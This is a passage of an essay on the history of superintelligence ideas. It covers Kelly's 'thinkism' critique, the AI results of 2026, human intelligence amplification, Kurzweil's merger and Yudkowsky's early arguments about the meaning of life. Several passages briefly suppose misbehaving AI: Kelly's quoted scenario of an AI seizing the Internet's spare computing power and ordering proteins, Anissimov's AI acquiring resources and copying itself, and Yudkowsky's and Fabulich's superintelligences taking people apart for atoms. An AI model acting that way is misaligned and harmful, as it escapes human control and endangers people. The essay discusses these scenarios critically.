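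Max More made a related objection in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He accepted that AI would one day match people, but he doubted that everything would change within days or weeks and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of corporations and much slower people. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades but had begun to show clear gains in productivity only in the last few years, after reorganizing their work around them. More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but he didn't think he could change the world single-handedly even then.

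Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named this objection in 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he defined thinkism as the belief that one only has to think about problems smartly enough to solve them. He quoted a scenario in which an AI takes over the Internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few more, and orders some from laboratories by email. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build advanced nanotechnology.

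Kelly answered that nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Scientists have to get the data from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Being smarter doesn't speed up the metabolism of the cells they study. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations would help, but scientists would have to check them against the real thing, which also takes time. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly added that experience and creativity, as well as intelligence, help solve problems. Kelly (2017) listed the idea that an exploding superintelligence "can solve most of our problems" among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

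This is a good argument against the two-day scenario but a much weaker one against wanting a superintelligence. Kelly himself thought a machine smarter than people might well exist by 2045, and he expected it to speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. If it produced a cure for cancer after fifteen years of trials, most people would still be very glad it had been built. The delay matters most to people who need the machine by a certain date. Kelly's example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until the Singularity and would be 97 in 2045.

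Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied to Kelly in *Think Twice*. He argued that people often have all the facts they need but fail to see what follows from them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People had lenses for well over two thousand years before they built a microscope good enough to discover cells. A better mind might also need less data to reach the same conclusion. He cited an experiment in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only six by seven pixels.

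The late inventions show that thought is sometimes what is missing, but not how often, because Anissimov picked cases in which it was. The Napoleon experiment supports Kelly at least as well. People can recognize a face from 42 pixels because they have looked at faces all their lives and have seen Napoleon's before. An AI studying how cells age would have no such store of data until someone had done the experiments.

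Anissimov also denied that research has a fixed speed. By his rough estimate, innovation went three to four times faster than usual during the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. He thought an AI could get the same effect by acquiring resources, making thousands of copies of itself to do research, and never getting tired. This is a fair reply to the view that nature alone determines the speed of research. But wartime governments got their results by putting large amounts of money, staff and equipment into research, and More and Kelly said a clever machine would still need these.

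Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to settle how much each side was right in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much more one gets by adding a little of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei listed what would limit progress when intelligence is plentiful, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought these would severely limit intelligence at first. Over time it would find ways around some of them, for instance by designing experiments that yield more information, but never around the laws of physics. He guessed that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to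 ten.

That is about ten times the normal speed, which is much slower than the scenario Kelly attacked but much faster than people who expect business as usual would predict. It is only a guess, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI. But it shifts the dispute from whether intelligence solves problems to how much it helps with each kind of problem, and by late 2026 there was some evidence about that.

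### The results of 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test of Good's argument, because mathematicians need very little besides thought. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The conjecture limits how far quantum computers can outdo classical ones on most inputs.

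Very able people had worked on these problems for years. They could read the same literature as the machines and had all the paper they wanted, so they mostly lacked the right idea, as Good and Yudkowsky predicted for problems of this sort. The machines' solutions also show that machines can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out.

The evidence from biology, which bears directly on the protein scenario that Kelly mocked, is more mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialized models. OpenAI said that 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). Binding means sticking to a chosen molecule, which is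 often the first thing a drug has to do.

So roughly eight designs in nine failed, and people learned which ones by making and testing them. Kelly was right that thinking would not replace the laboratory. But at an 11% success rate, a laboratory has to test only about nine designs, on average, to find one that binds. If every design had the same independent chance, a batch of twenty would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. Intelligence has made these experiments more productive, much as Amodei expected. The slower work comes afterwards. Most molecules that bind never become medicines, and finding out whether one is safe still means giving it to animals and people and waiting.

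The third result concerns Good's central idea, that machines would help build better machines. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

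This shows that the feedback Good described is real, but it does not yet show an explosion. A single doubling of the rate is consistent with the start of Yudkowsky's series, in which each improvement comes sooner than the last. It is also consistent with AI giving research a large one-time boost and the work then becoming harder, as Hanson expected. If the next doubling arrives much sooner than this one did, and the one after that sooner still, the evidence would favor Good's version.

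### Why mathematics is weak evidence about war and poverty

AI's ability to prove in three days what mathematicians could not prove in years is poor evidence that it will soon deal with war and poverty, because a mathematical problem lacks almost everything that makes those problems difficult. Everyone agrees on what would count as a solution, and a computer can check a proof step by step without anyone having to trust its author. Once the proof exists, the problem is solved, with no need for political agreement.

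Poverty is partly a technical problem, and there the argument has some force. Cheaper energy, better crops and new vaccines would all help poor people, and an AI that can design proteins could contribute to some of these. But many people are poor in places where the remedies are already known. Children still die of diseases that cheap vaccines and clean water prevent. Those places lack money, competent administration, or the consent of people who benefit from present arrangements. An AI could propose better institutions, but a country would still need years to find out whether a reform works. The AI might persuade the people who refuse its advice, but if it failed, it would need power over them. That would make it much harder to meet Good's condition that the machine stay docile.

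War depends even more on what people want. Some wars begin because governments misjudge each other's strength or intentions, and better forecasts might prevent a few of those. Others begin because two governments want the same territory and each knows that the other wants it. Good's summit conference by satellite does not address this problem. He supposed that the American and Russian machines would choose to merge, but he also wanted machines to be docile. A machine that served the American government faithfully would have no reason to merge with one that did the same for the Russian government unless the two governments had already made peace. Until then, each government would have a much better strategist, and the one with the better machine might decide it no longer had to compromise.

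## Making ourselves smarter instead of building smarter machines

Good wanted a machine that would do people's hardest thinking for them, while many transhumanists wanted to do that thinking themselves. A machine that proved every open conjecture might bring them better drugs and cheaper energy, but they still wouldn't be able to follow the proofs, and understanding such things was a large part of what they wanted.

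### The wish to become posthuman

The Extropians wrote this wish into their founding document. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates the document's first version to 1990. In version 3.0, from 1998, More made self-transformation the second of seven principles. He described humans as a transitional stage between their animal past and a posthuman future. A posthuman is a being whose basic abilities so far exceed ours that it no longer clearly counts as human. He listed meditation, critical thinking and learning techniques alongside brain drugs and computer networks as ways to reach that future.

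In this plan, AI is mainly something people would absorb. Max More expected Extropians to "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and eventually to integrate intelligent technology into themselves. Each person would decide whether and how to change, and would accept the risk. He ruled out coercion, even for the good of the whole.

More also argued that people who trust God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve their problems become passive and end up believing in dogmas. He did not mention superintelligence there, but the same criticism applies to anyone who plans to build a superintelligence and leave everything to it.

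More mostly declared these values, while Bostrom (2003) argued for them in *Transhumanist Values*. He began with chimpanzees, which cannot understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society. Human brains have limits too. Nobody can picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or read and remember every book in the Library of Congress. So, he reasoned, there are probably thoughts, feelings and ways of living that people cannot have or even imagine. Some of these may be extremely valuable, which gives people a reason to seek the means to explore them. He made the opportunity to explore this "posthuman realm" the core value of transhumanism.

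Bostrom argued that people can value things they cannot comprehend. He drew on a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, which holds that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. A deaf person who would love music if they could hear it already values music in this sense. People may likewise already hold posthuman values, so exploring them would not mean giving up the values they have now.

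That makes the aim coherent, but a posthuman way of living could also fail Lewis's test, because a person who fully understood it might be glad to have avoided it. The argument therefore supports careful exploration much better than an irreversible leap, and Bostrom did recommend small steps. He also wanted everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman and the freedom to stay as they were.

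Bostrom wrote in the *Transhumanist FAQ* that, besides intelligence, many transhumanists hoped for control over their moods and desires, freedom from petty irritation, a greater capacity for love and art, and states of consciousness that present brains cannot produce. An AI could not have these experiences for them. But it might invent the technology that made them possible, so a person who cared only about being transformed could still want AI to come first.

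### Vinge on amplifying human intelligence

Vinge compared making people smarter with building smarter machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used "intelligence amplification", or IA, for anything that improves people's ability to get information and communicate it. Much of this was already happening without anyone thinking of it in those terms. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test.

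He thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. To build an artificial mind, researchers have to work out what human minds are and then build a machine that is all of that, whereas to amplify a mind they can start with one that already works.

Vinge suggested projects such as teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, tools that combined an artist's taste with a computer's graphics, and direct links to the brain. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. Plugging into the optic nerve might give about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He thought the brain might have to grow around the device, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

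Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was safer than building smarter machines, but he admitted that he hadn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon".

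This is a fair worry about giving anyone enormous power, but evolution also gave people affection, pity and a sense of fairness. A mind built from scratch would have no inherited aggression, but it would also lack these feelings unless its builders knew how to put them in. People also know more about a friend of forty years than about a new program, though they got to know that friend when he could not overpower everyone else.

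### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky was at first keen on altering brains. In November 1996 he announced two essays in a message titled *Sites*: *Staring into the Singularity* and one explaining why making people smarter would be difficult. Yudkowsky (1996) stated the law in *Algernon's Law* as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

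The reasoning is that mutations keep producing small changes to the brain. If a simple change made people much smarter without any drawback, those who had it would have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it. Since not everyone does, any such change must have had a drawback that outweighed its benefit to our ancestors.

In *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a post about drugs that are supposed to improve thinking, Yudkowsky (1997) sorted the possible drawbacks into three kinds. The smarter person might get lynched or lose interest in having children. The change might run into a biological limit, such as the energy the brain uses or the width of the birth canal. Or one mental ability might improve while others got worse, which was the case he cared about most.

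He illustrated it with a search through possible choices. Suppose an ability works by looking ahead, with two options at every step. Looking ten steps ahead means considering

2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possibilities,

and looking eleven steps ahead means considering 2,048. If the brain needs about one neuron for each possibility, then doubling the neurons improves the search by only 10%. If those neurons came from a second ability of the same size, that ability would be gone, in exchange for one extra step. Real brains don't allocate neurons this neatly, but the example shows why taking resources from one ability to strengthen another can be a bad bargain.

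Yudkowsky published the law partly because he feared that some "wannabe transhuman" would run a current into his frontal cortex and expect to become a superman. But he didn't want people to give up. He proposed using implanted electrodes to stimulate an emotion in children, so that their growing brains would devote more of themselves to the abilities connected with that emotion. He required the children's own informed consent. He accepted that they would have blind spots, since humanity would gain people who could solve problems nobody else could.

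The law, however, concerns how many descendants people leave, and few people want a better memory in order to leave more. Michael Bowling made this objection on the Extropians list, writing that as an Extropian he considered the fitness of his genes a "non-issue, if not an annoyance". Others had treated the law as if it ruled out enhancement without side effects. Yudkowsky replied that it was a tool, more like Murphy's Law in engineering than a law of physics.

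In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) test a proposed enhancement by asking why people have not already evolved to have it. They accept three kinds of answer: the tradeoffs may have changed since our ancestors' time, people may want something other than what evolution selected for, or the change may need tools and materials that evolution did not have. They advise caution when none of these answers applies.

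Food is their clearest example of a tradeoff that has changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for about 60% of metabolism. A brain that used more energy could have killed a hunter-gatherer when food was scarce. Someone with plenty of food would hardly notice the difference, and might welcome burning more calories. Surgeons can also now deliver babies whose heads would once have been too large. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore pass the test. A drug that reduced sleep might not, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

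People also need their brains for different things now. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe note in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), an updated version of *The Wisdom of Nature*, that evolution has had little time to select for reading or formal mathematics. A change that improved both but weakened the sense of smell might have been disastrous on the savannah, but it would be useful to an accountant today.

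So Algernon's Law fails as a general argument against making people smarter. But passing the test removes only one objection to a treatment. Someone still has to find the treatment, and its benefits may be modest. Bostrom and his colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. Even if brain size caused the entire correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger than average would add only about six IQ points. Parents might well want that gain for a child, but it is far too small to produce superintelligence.

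Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the Singularity depended on people who modified brains. By February 2000, in *Neurohacking*, he thought such changes were "not significant on the scale of 'superintelligence'" (Yudkowsky, 2000). To reach superintelligence, one would have to replace most of the brain with something faster, which requires much of the knowledge needed to build an AI and a great deal of surgery. Programmers can also copy an AI, test a thousand versions and delete the failures, which nobody can do with patients. It could make sense for someone who wanted to become a greater mind to build an AI and ask it to do the upgrading, if it was willing.

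*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are not intelligent enough to handle the creation of human-level AI, and proposes first producing many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the average. By chance, only about one person in 10<sup>12</sup> would be that intelligent, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. If the method works on embryos, the first of these people will need about twenty years to grow up, so the plan depends on AI developers being slow or agreeing to wait.

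### Kurzweil's merger with machines

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that people could build smarter machines and also become smarter themselves. He expected nanobots, which are robots the size of blood cells, to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers. As the computers improved, the people connected to them would improve too.

He didn't think Algernon's Law was much of an obstacle, though he didn't mention it by name. Asked whether nature was optimal, he replied, "Not at all." Connections between neurons perform about 200 operations per second, which by his figures is at least a million times slower than electronics. This speed gap fits the third kind of answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's test, since evolution could not have built transistors into our ancestors' brains.

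Kurzweil attached dates to all of this, and several have now arrived.

| Kurzweil's forecast in 2005 | His date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective models of every region of the brain | Mid-2020s | Not achieved |
| Mature nanotechnology, including medical nanobots | 2020s | Not achieved |
| AI at the human level | End of the 2020s | Ahead of the best people in some fields |
| The nonbiological part of people's intelligence predominates | 2030s | Not yet due |
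| The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity (JD Supra, 2024). He was still giving both dates in September 2026 (itmania.hu, 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). In the sequel, he expects that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. In 2005 he spoke of a trillions-fold gain, but for civilization as a whole. He also now says that people will defeat aging by 2032, meaning that medicine will add at least a year of healthy life for every year lived. Gefen (2026) reported in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that scientists are "far from convinced".

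Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks good, and it was bold in 2005. But it doesn't make the merger of people and machines more credible, because the merger depends on nanobots. In his original schedule, nanotechnology matures in the same decade that AI reaches the human level, so people can start upgrading themselves just as machines catch up. If AI arrives on time and the nanobots are twenty years late, machines will be more intelligent than people for a long time before people can merge with them. Very capable AI might shorten the delay by designing the nanobots, but people would then be relying on the machines' help.

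### Whether the person would still be there

Even if the technology works, people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". The resulting mind would remember being the original person and would say that it felt fine, so asking it wouldn't show whether that person had survived.

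In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom considered the objection that enhancing a person might end that person's existence. He pointed out that education can transform someone's intellectual life and that nobody thinks it kills the student. Adding abilities also seems less dangerous than losing them through brain damage. If most of what a person is now survives, including their important memories, activities and feelings, extra abilities would not easily end that person's existence.

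That is convincing for a better memory or a doubled IQ. It is harder to apply to a millionfold increase, where everything the person used to be could survive intact but make up only a tiny part of the new mind. Whether the person has survived depends on whether identity requires only that the old parts remain, or also that they still matter to what the mind thinks and does. Vinge saw this difficulty in 1993. He thought a mind that never grew could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. But he wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that kept growing could have with the soul it had started as.

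Bostrom's second reply was that survival in the strict sense isn't everything. People can care about things other than themselves, or be satisfied if some parts of them flourish. Some people will accept this, but it changes the aim, because someone who wanted to experience a greater mind from the inside gains nothing if a stranger experiences it instead.

There is a related problem about who would do the thinking. Kurzweil himself said that machine intelligence doubles every year while biological intelligence stays essentially fixed. If the two halves of a merged mind start out equal, the biological share after *n* years is

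1 / (1 + 2<sup>*n*</sup>).

That is about 0.1 percent after ten years and about one part in a million after twenty. By then, removing the brain would barely affect what the merged mind could do.

Kurzweil replies that the machine part is human too. "We created that," he told Fortune, and he called it a way of "expanding who we are". People also create their children, though, and having children doesn't let them survive death. A better reply is that the small biological part could stay in charge, as an owner can control a company without doing any of its work. But if the machine part runs a million times faster, each second the brain spends on a decision is equivalent to a wait of more than eleven days for the rest of the mind. Merged minds that stopped consulting their brains would therefore outperform those that didn't.

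Chess is a small example of this pressure. Teams of humans and computers, of the sort Vinge proposed, outplayed computers alone for some years, until the programs became so strong that a human partner could add little.

### Implants and AI in 2026

Brain implants are far behind AI. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has put wireless chips into the brains of a small number of people, and paralyzed patients have used them to control computers with their thoughts. This helps the patients greatly and is close to what Vinge suggested for stroke victims, but it restores an ability that healthy people already have. No drug or implant makes a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, while AI systems have proved conjectures that human mathematicians had failed for years to prove.

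Kurzweil joined another company, Subsense, as an adviser in September 2026. Subsense wants to avoid surgery by having people inhale charged nanoparticles. A cap containing magnetic coils would control the particles inside the brain. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that the company had raised $27 million and was experimenting on mice. The cap Subsense showed visitors was a non-working mock-up.

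In a looser sense, people may have begun to merge with AI already, by using it all day. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the critic Émile Torres (2026) describes with alarm how people are getting used to a push to digitize the whole world, including humanity. More and Bostrom had insisted that each person should choose whether to change. A worker whose colleagues all use AI has less choice than More and Bostrom had in mind, and would face more pressure if those colleagues had implants.

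Kurzweil told the audience at Subsense that smartphones slow down people's access to AI and that he wanted to merge them with the brain. But the slow part is often understanding what the AI produces. A mathematician can download an AI's proof in a second and then spend months trying to understand it. To save her those months, an implant would have to do some of the understanding for her, not just deliver the proof faster.

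## Yudkowsky's essays of 1996 to 2004 and the search for what is worth doing

Yudkowsky's early essays began from the worry that people might want the wrong things, whereas Good and Kurzweil offered ways to get more of what people already wanted. He thought that if there is a fact about what is worth doing, humans are probably not intelligent enough to discover it, so the best thing they can do is create a mind that is. Fabulich compared this reason to Deep Thought when he answered Nordahl. Yudkowsky later decided that it was mistaken, and he now wants governments to stop anyone from building such a mind.

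### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky dated his interest to a library copy of a book by Vinge. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled reading one sentence on page 47, about the world passing beyond human understanding, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, at seventeen, he published *Staring into the Singularity*. In the announcement, Yudkowsky said that the essay explained why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and that it included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (The announcement is better evidence of what he thought in 1996 than the surviving essay. A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a LessWrong post, could find no version older than 2000.)

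He called it interim because he didn't claim to know the real one. Two weeks later, a subscriber who signed as Twirlip asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer, since to Twirlip the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed Twirlip. Yudkowsky replied with a theory of goals. Most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue in order to stop an itch. If a tissue is within reach, crossing the room is pointless, so it helps to ask what justifies a goal. But anyone who keeps asking soon reaches goals that evolution or upbringing simply put there, such as wanting the itch to stop.

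Yudkowsky defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself. He compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused beginning of everything else. Since such a goal would not depend on what anyone wanted, he expected it to apply to everyone. He could not find it, so he adopted a stand-in, "Find the Meaning via Singularity".

In February 1997 he put the same theory into a few lines of program code during an argument with another subscriber, John K. Clark. In the code, reproduction has a value of 400 and embarrassment a value of −300, and neither has any justification. Dressing properly gets its value from those two. It helps with reproduction, with a weight of 0.32, and works against embarrassment, with a weight of −0.74, so it is worth

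400 × 0.32 + (−300) × (−0.74) = 128 + 222 = 350.

The 350 follows from the other numbers, but nothing supports the 400 or the −300. Yudkowsky thought Clark was happy to act on values like these, but he himself wanted to act only on what he could justify. He wrote that value relative to an observer was "nothing to me".

Yudkowsky was right that reasons have to stop somewhere, but they may stop at something a person just wants rather than at a goal that justifies itself. Even if every chain of reasons ended in a self-justifying goal, different people's chains could end in different goals. The comparison with the First Cause has the same weakness, because every chain of causes could have a beginning without all of them having the same one.

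### The Meaning of Life FAQ

By 1999 Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that starts with a blank slate could reason its way to a goal. He began *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) with humanity's place in the cosmos, which he said was "to become or create our successors". He made the argument about AI in the central section, which takes up a humbler question, "Why should I get up in the morning?" An admirer quotes that section in a LessWrong post, *Real meaning of life has been found*.

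He had explained how in February 1999, during the exchange about whether to make superintelligences respect human rights, in which his opponent was Bostrom. Yudkowsky wrote the argument partly in logical notation, and Bostrom restated it in terms of expected value. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Either at least one goal has real value, or none does.
2. If none does, every choice is as good as every other, so no choice can be a mistake.
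3. One can therefore act as if some goal has real value, without having to believe it.
4. Nobody knows which goal that is, but a mind much more intelligent than a human's would be more likely to find out and to act on what it found.
5. So the thing to do for now is to create such a mind.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that anything has real value. If something does, achieving it is worth 100 units, and the chance of achieving it is 50% with a superintelligence and 20% without one. The expected values are then

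build: 0.1 × (0.5 × 100) + 0.9 × 0 = 5

don't build: 0.1 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.9 × 0 = 2

If the 10% becomes 90%, the totals become 45 and 18. Building is two and a half times as good either way, because the chance that anything has value multiplies both totals equally. Yudkowsky wrote that this unknown probability "cancels out". Someone nearly certain that life is meaningless would still get the same advice, which may be why he wrote in 1998 that the odds could vary between 0% and 90% with little effect on his dedication.

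The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a person who doubts God's existence should believe anyway, because a believer loses little if God doesn't exist and gains everything if he does. A standard objection is that the wager leaves out other possible gods, including one who punishes people for believing for this reason, and Yudkowsky's argument turned out to have a similar gap.

A commenter on the LessWrong post raised another problem with the argument by asking why a machine with no goals would do the calculation at all. If it has some small goal, such as finishing the calculation, learning that a different goal would score higher gives it no reason to switch. A programmer could write the AI to do the calculation and act on the answer, but then it has a goal that the programmer chose. The argument works better for people, since many of them already want to do what is right and are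 unsure what that is.

### Why he expected a smarter mind to know better

Step 4 depends on the idea that intelligence helps with questions of value as it does with questions of physics. Yudkowsky defended this most fully in *The Singularitarian Principles*, under the heading "Intelligence". He asked whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, or Socrates the 1800s. He reasoned that people who make a complicated philosophical argument admit that almost everyone before them, including their own past selves, would have got the question wrong because they had never heard the argument. He thought he would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and he believed there was at least as much still to learn. He expected at least one of the arguments he didn't know to be as deep as this one, and called that "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian".

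This is a good reason to be modest about one's moral opinions. Aristotle, a very able philosopher, defended slavery. But the history is weaker evidence for building a superintelligence than Yudkowsky thought. He wrote in the FAQ that the human brain had not changed in fifty thousand years, and that hunter-gatherers and Internet executives differed only in knowledge and culture. If so, people made any progress in ethics between Socrates and the 1800s with the same brains. They had more time and more arguments to work with, and more kinds of people eventually got a hearing. So the history supports letting people argue for a few more centuries at least as strongly as it supports building a smarter mind. Yudkowsky would have answered that they didn't have centuries, because he expected nanotechnology to cause a war first.

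But he was right in that passage that an argument could overturn much of what he believed. Within a few years he came across one that did, and he gave up his belief that a smarter mind would be a better one.

### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom raised two objections the day after Yudkowsky sent him the argument. If people know nothing about objective value, he wrote, then for all they know it is horribly bad to go looking for it. In the sums above, the 100 could then just as well be −100. If the two are equally likely, both lines come to zero and there is no longer any reason to build. Step 4 therefore needs some prior knowledge of what is valuable.

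Yudkowsky thought people had at least a small basis for judging what is worth doing. He had already told Bostrom that nobody knows morality to be arbitrary, and that joy is more likely to be good than pain. He compared making choices, which requires some difference in how likely the options are to be good, to running a heat engine, which needs a difference in temperature but not necessarily a large one. But in the same message he said he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct, because evolution had produced it and it was therefore unlikely to match the right thing to do. Evolution also produced the feeling that joy is better than pain. If that origin discredits the survival instinct, it should discredit this feeling too, which would leave him no basis for choosing.

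Bostrom's other objection was that an agent acts rationally if it pursues its own present preferences. On his view, someone who would rather play the video game *Duke Nukem* than search for objective values is not noble, but he is not irrational either. People who think rationality requires more than this will disagree, and Bostrom's message doesn't refute them. But Yudkowsky needed them to be right, because he believed his argument would convince any mind that could reason, whatever it started out wanting.

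The exchange continued into March. Yudkowsky said that his fundamental values had changed from surviving, to serving humanity, to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom answered that this sounded like "do what is the best thing to do", which was "entirely vacuous". Yudkowsky replied that he would not try to bring about a Singularity if he thought it was wrong, so doing right ranked higher. That is a fair answer for a person, who can recognize a good deal of what is right without being able to define it. A machine would need a test for recognizing what is right. Its programmers would have to choose that test using human intelligence, and their choice would decide much of what the machine found.

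### Fabulich's third possibility

On March 24, 1999, Fabulich objected to step 1, mainly to its logic, in the same message that gave the earlier example of the AI that breaks him down for spare parts. Yudkowsky had treated "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" as the only two possibilities. Fabulich pointed out a third, that some goals have value to one agent and not to anyone else. He wrote that his own goals were "very real goals" even though they had value only to him.

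Yudkowsky could have defended step 1 by counting value to one agent as real value. There would then be only two possibilities, but step 5 would no longer follow. The superintelligence might discover exactly what is valuable to itself, and Fabulich would have no reason to want it to succeed.

The third possibility also changes the sum, because it doesn't come to zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something has the same value for everyone, a 60% chance that nothing has any, and a 30% chance that value is relative to the agent. In the last case, let building the AI be worth −50 to Fabulich, since it may take him apart, and not building it be worth 20. Then

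build: 0.1 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−50) = −10

don't build: 0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 8

This treats a unit of value to Fabulich as equal to a unit of value to the universe, which is hard to justify, and with other numbers the calculation would come out in favor of building the AI. If the AI were likely to treat him well, for instance, the −50 would become positive. But then one has to know how the AI is likely to treat people before deciding whether to build it, and the original argument was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

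Yudkowsky answered the same morning that the relevant section was out of date. His design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI would assume only that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This explains how a machine could make choices even if value is relative, but it no longer gives Fabulich a reason to want the machine.

The argument still depended on Yudkowsky's belief that sufficiently intelligent minds all end up agreeing. The next day he wrote to another subscriber that neither of them would do anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have reached the same truth from any starting point. If he was right, it hardly matters who becomes a superintelligence or what that mind wants at first. This belief also explains his answer to Riley that December.

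### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave up this belief gradually. In 1996 he was sure that the "Powers", his name for vastly superhuman minds, would be ethical and would not kill people. He warned against giving them built-in rules like those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots, because the rules might interfere with their ethics. By September 1998 he thought he had got large parts of *Staring into the Singularity* wrong. He had noticed that his philosophy suited his wishes suspiciously well, since it promised that he would survive and become a Power himself. He was still certain that the Powers would be ethical, but he now accepted that they might take people apart for their atoms because it was efficient.

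By September 2000 Yudkowsky had divided the problem into two cases. If morality is objective, the AI should find out what it requires. If there is no "meaning of life", the AI should fall back on default goals its programmers had given it. He said he had once thought the search was a sufficient goal for an AI and would have professed no other goals himself. His new position was close to Bostrom's proposal of February 1999 to start AIs off with a respect for human rights that they could discard if they discovered an objective morality. At the time, Yudkowsky had said he could live with such an outcome but worried that goals imposed at the start might drive an AI insane.

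The defaults greatly change the original argument. Yudkowsky could ignore the case where nothing has objective value because every outcome in it counted as zero. Once the AI has default goals for that case, some outcomes in it are better than others. Programmers who choose bad defaults can then do terrible harm, so they can't just build the AI as fast as possible and let it work out the rest.

When Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical", and he still marked this as "probably true". He had also assumed that such ethics would take the form of kindness and love, but he now marked that as "unknown". He hoped that the ultimate good would turn out to be endless growth for every human being, and said he would choose that as the meaning of life if there was no ultimate good to find.

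Two months later Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. He still wanted a mind that could correct its makers. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer was wrong about what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would be smart enough to redesign itself to match. But he now thought the programmers had to give it this ability on purpose. The AI also had to keep to common sense about friendliness, such as not killing off humans, while it improved its philosophy.

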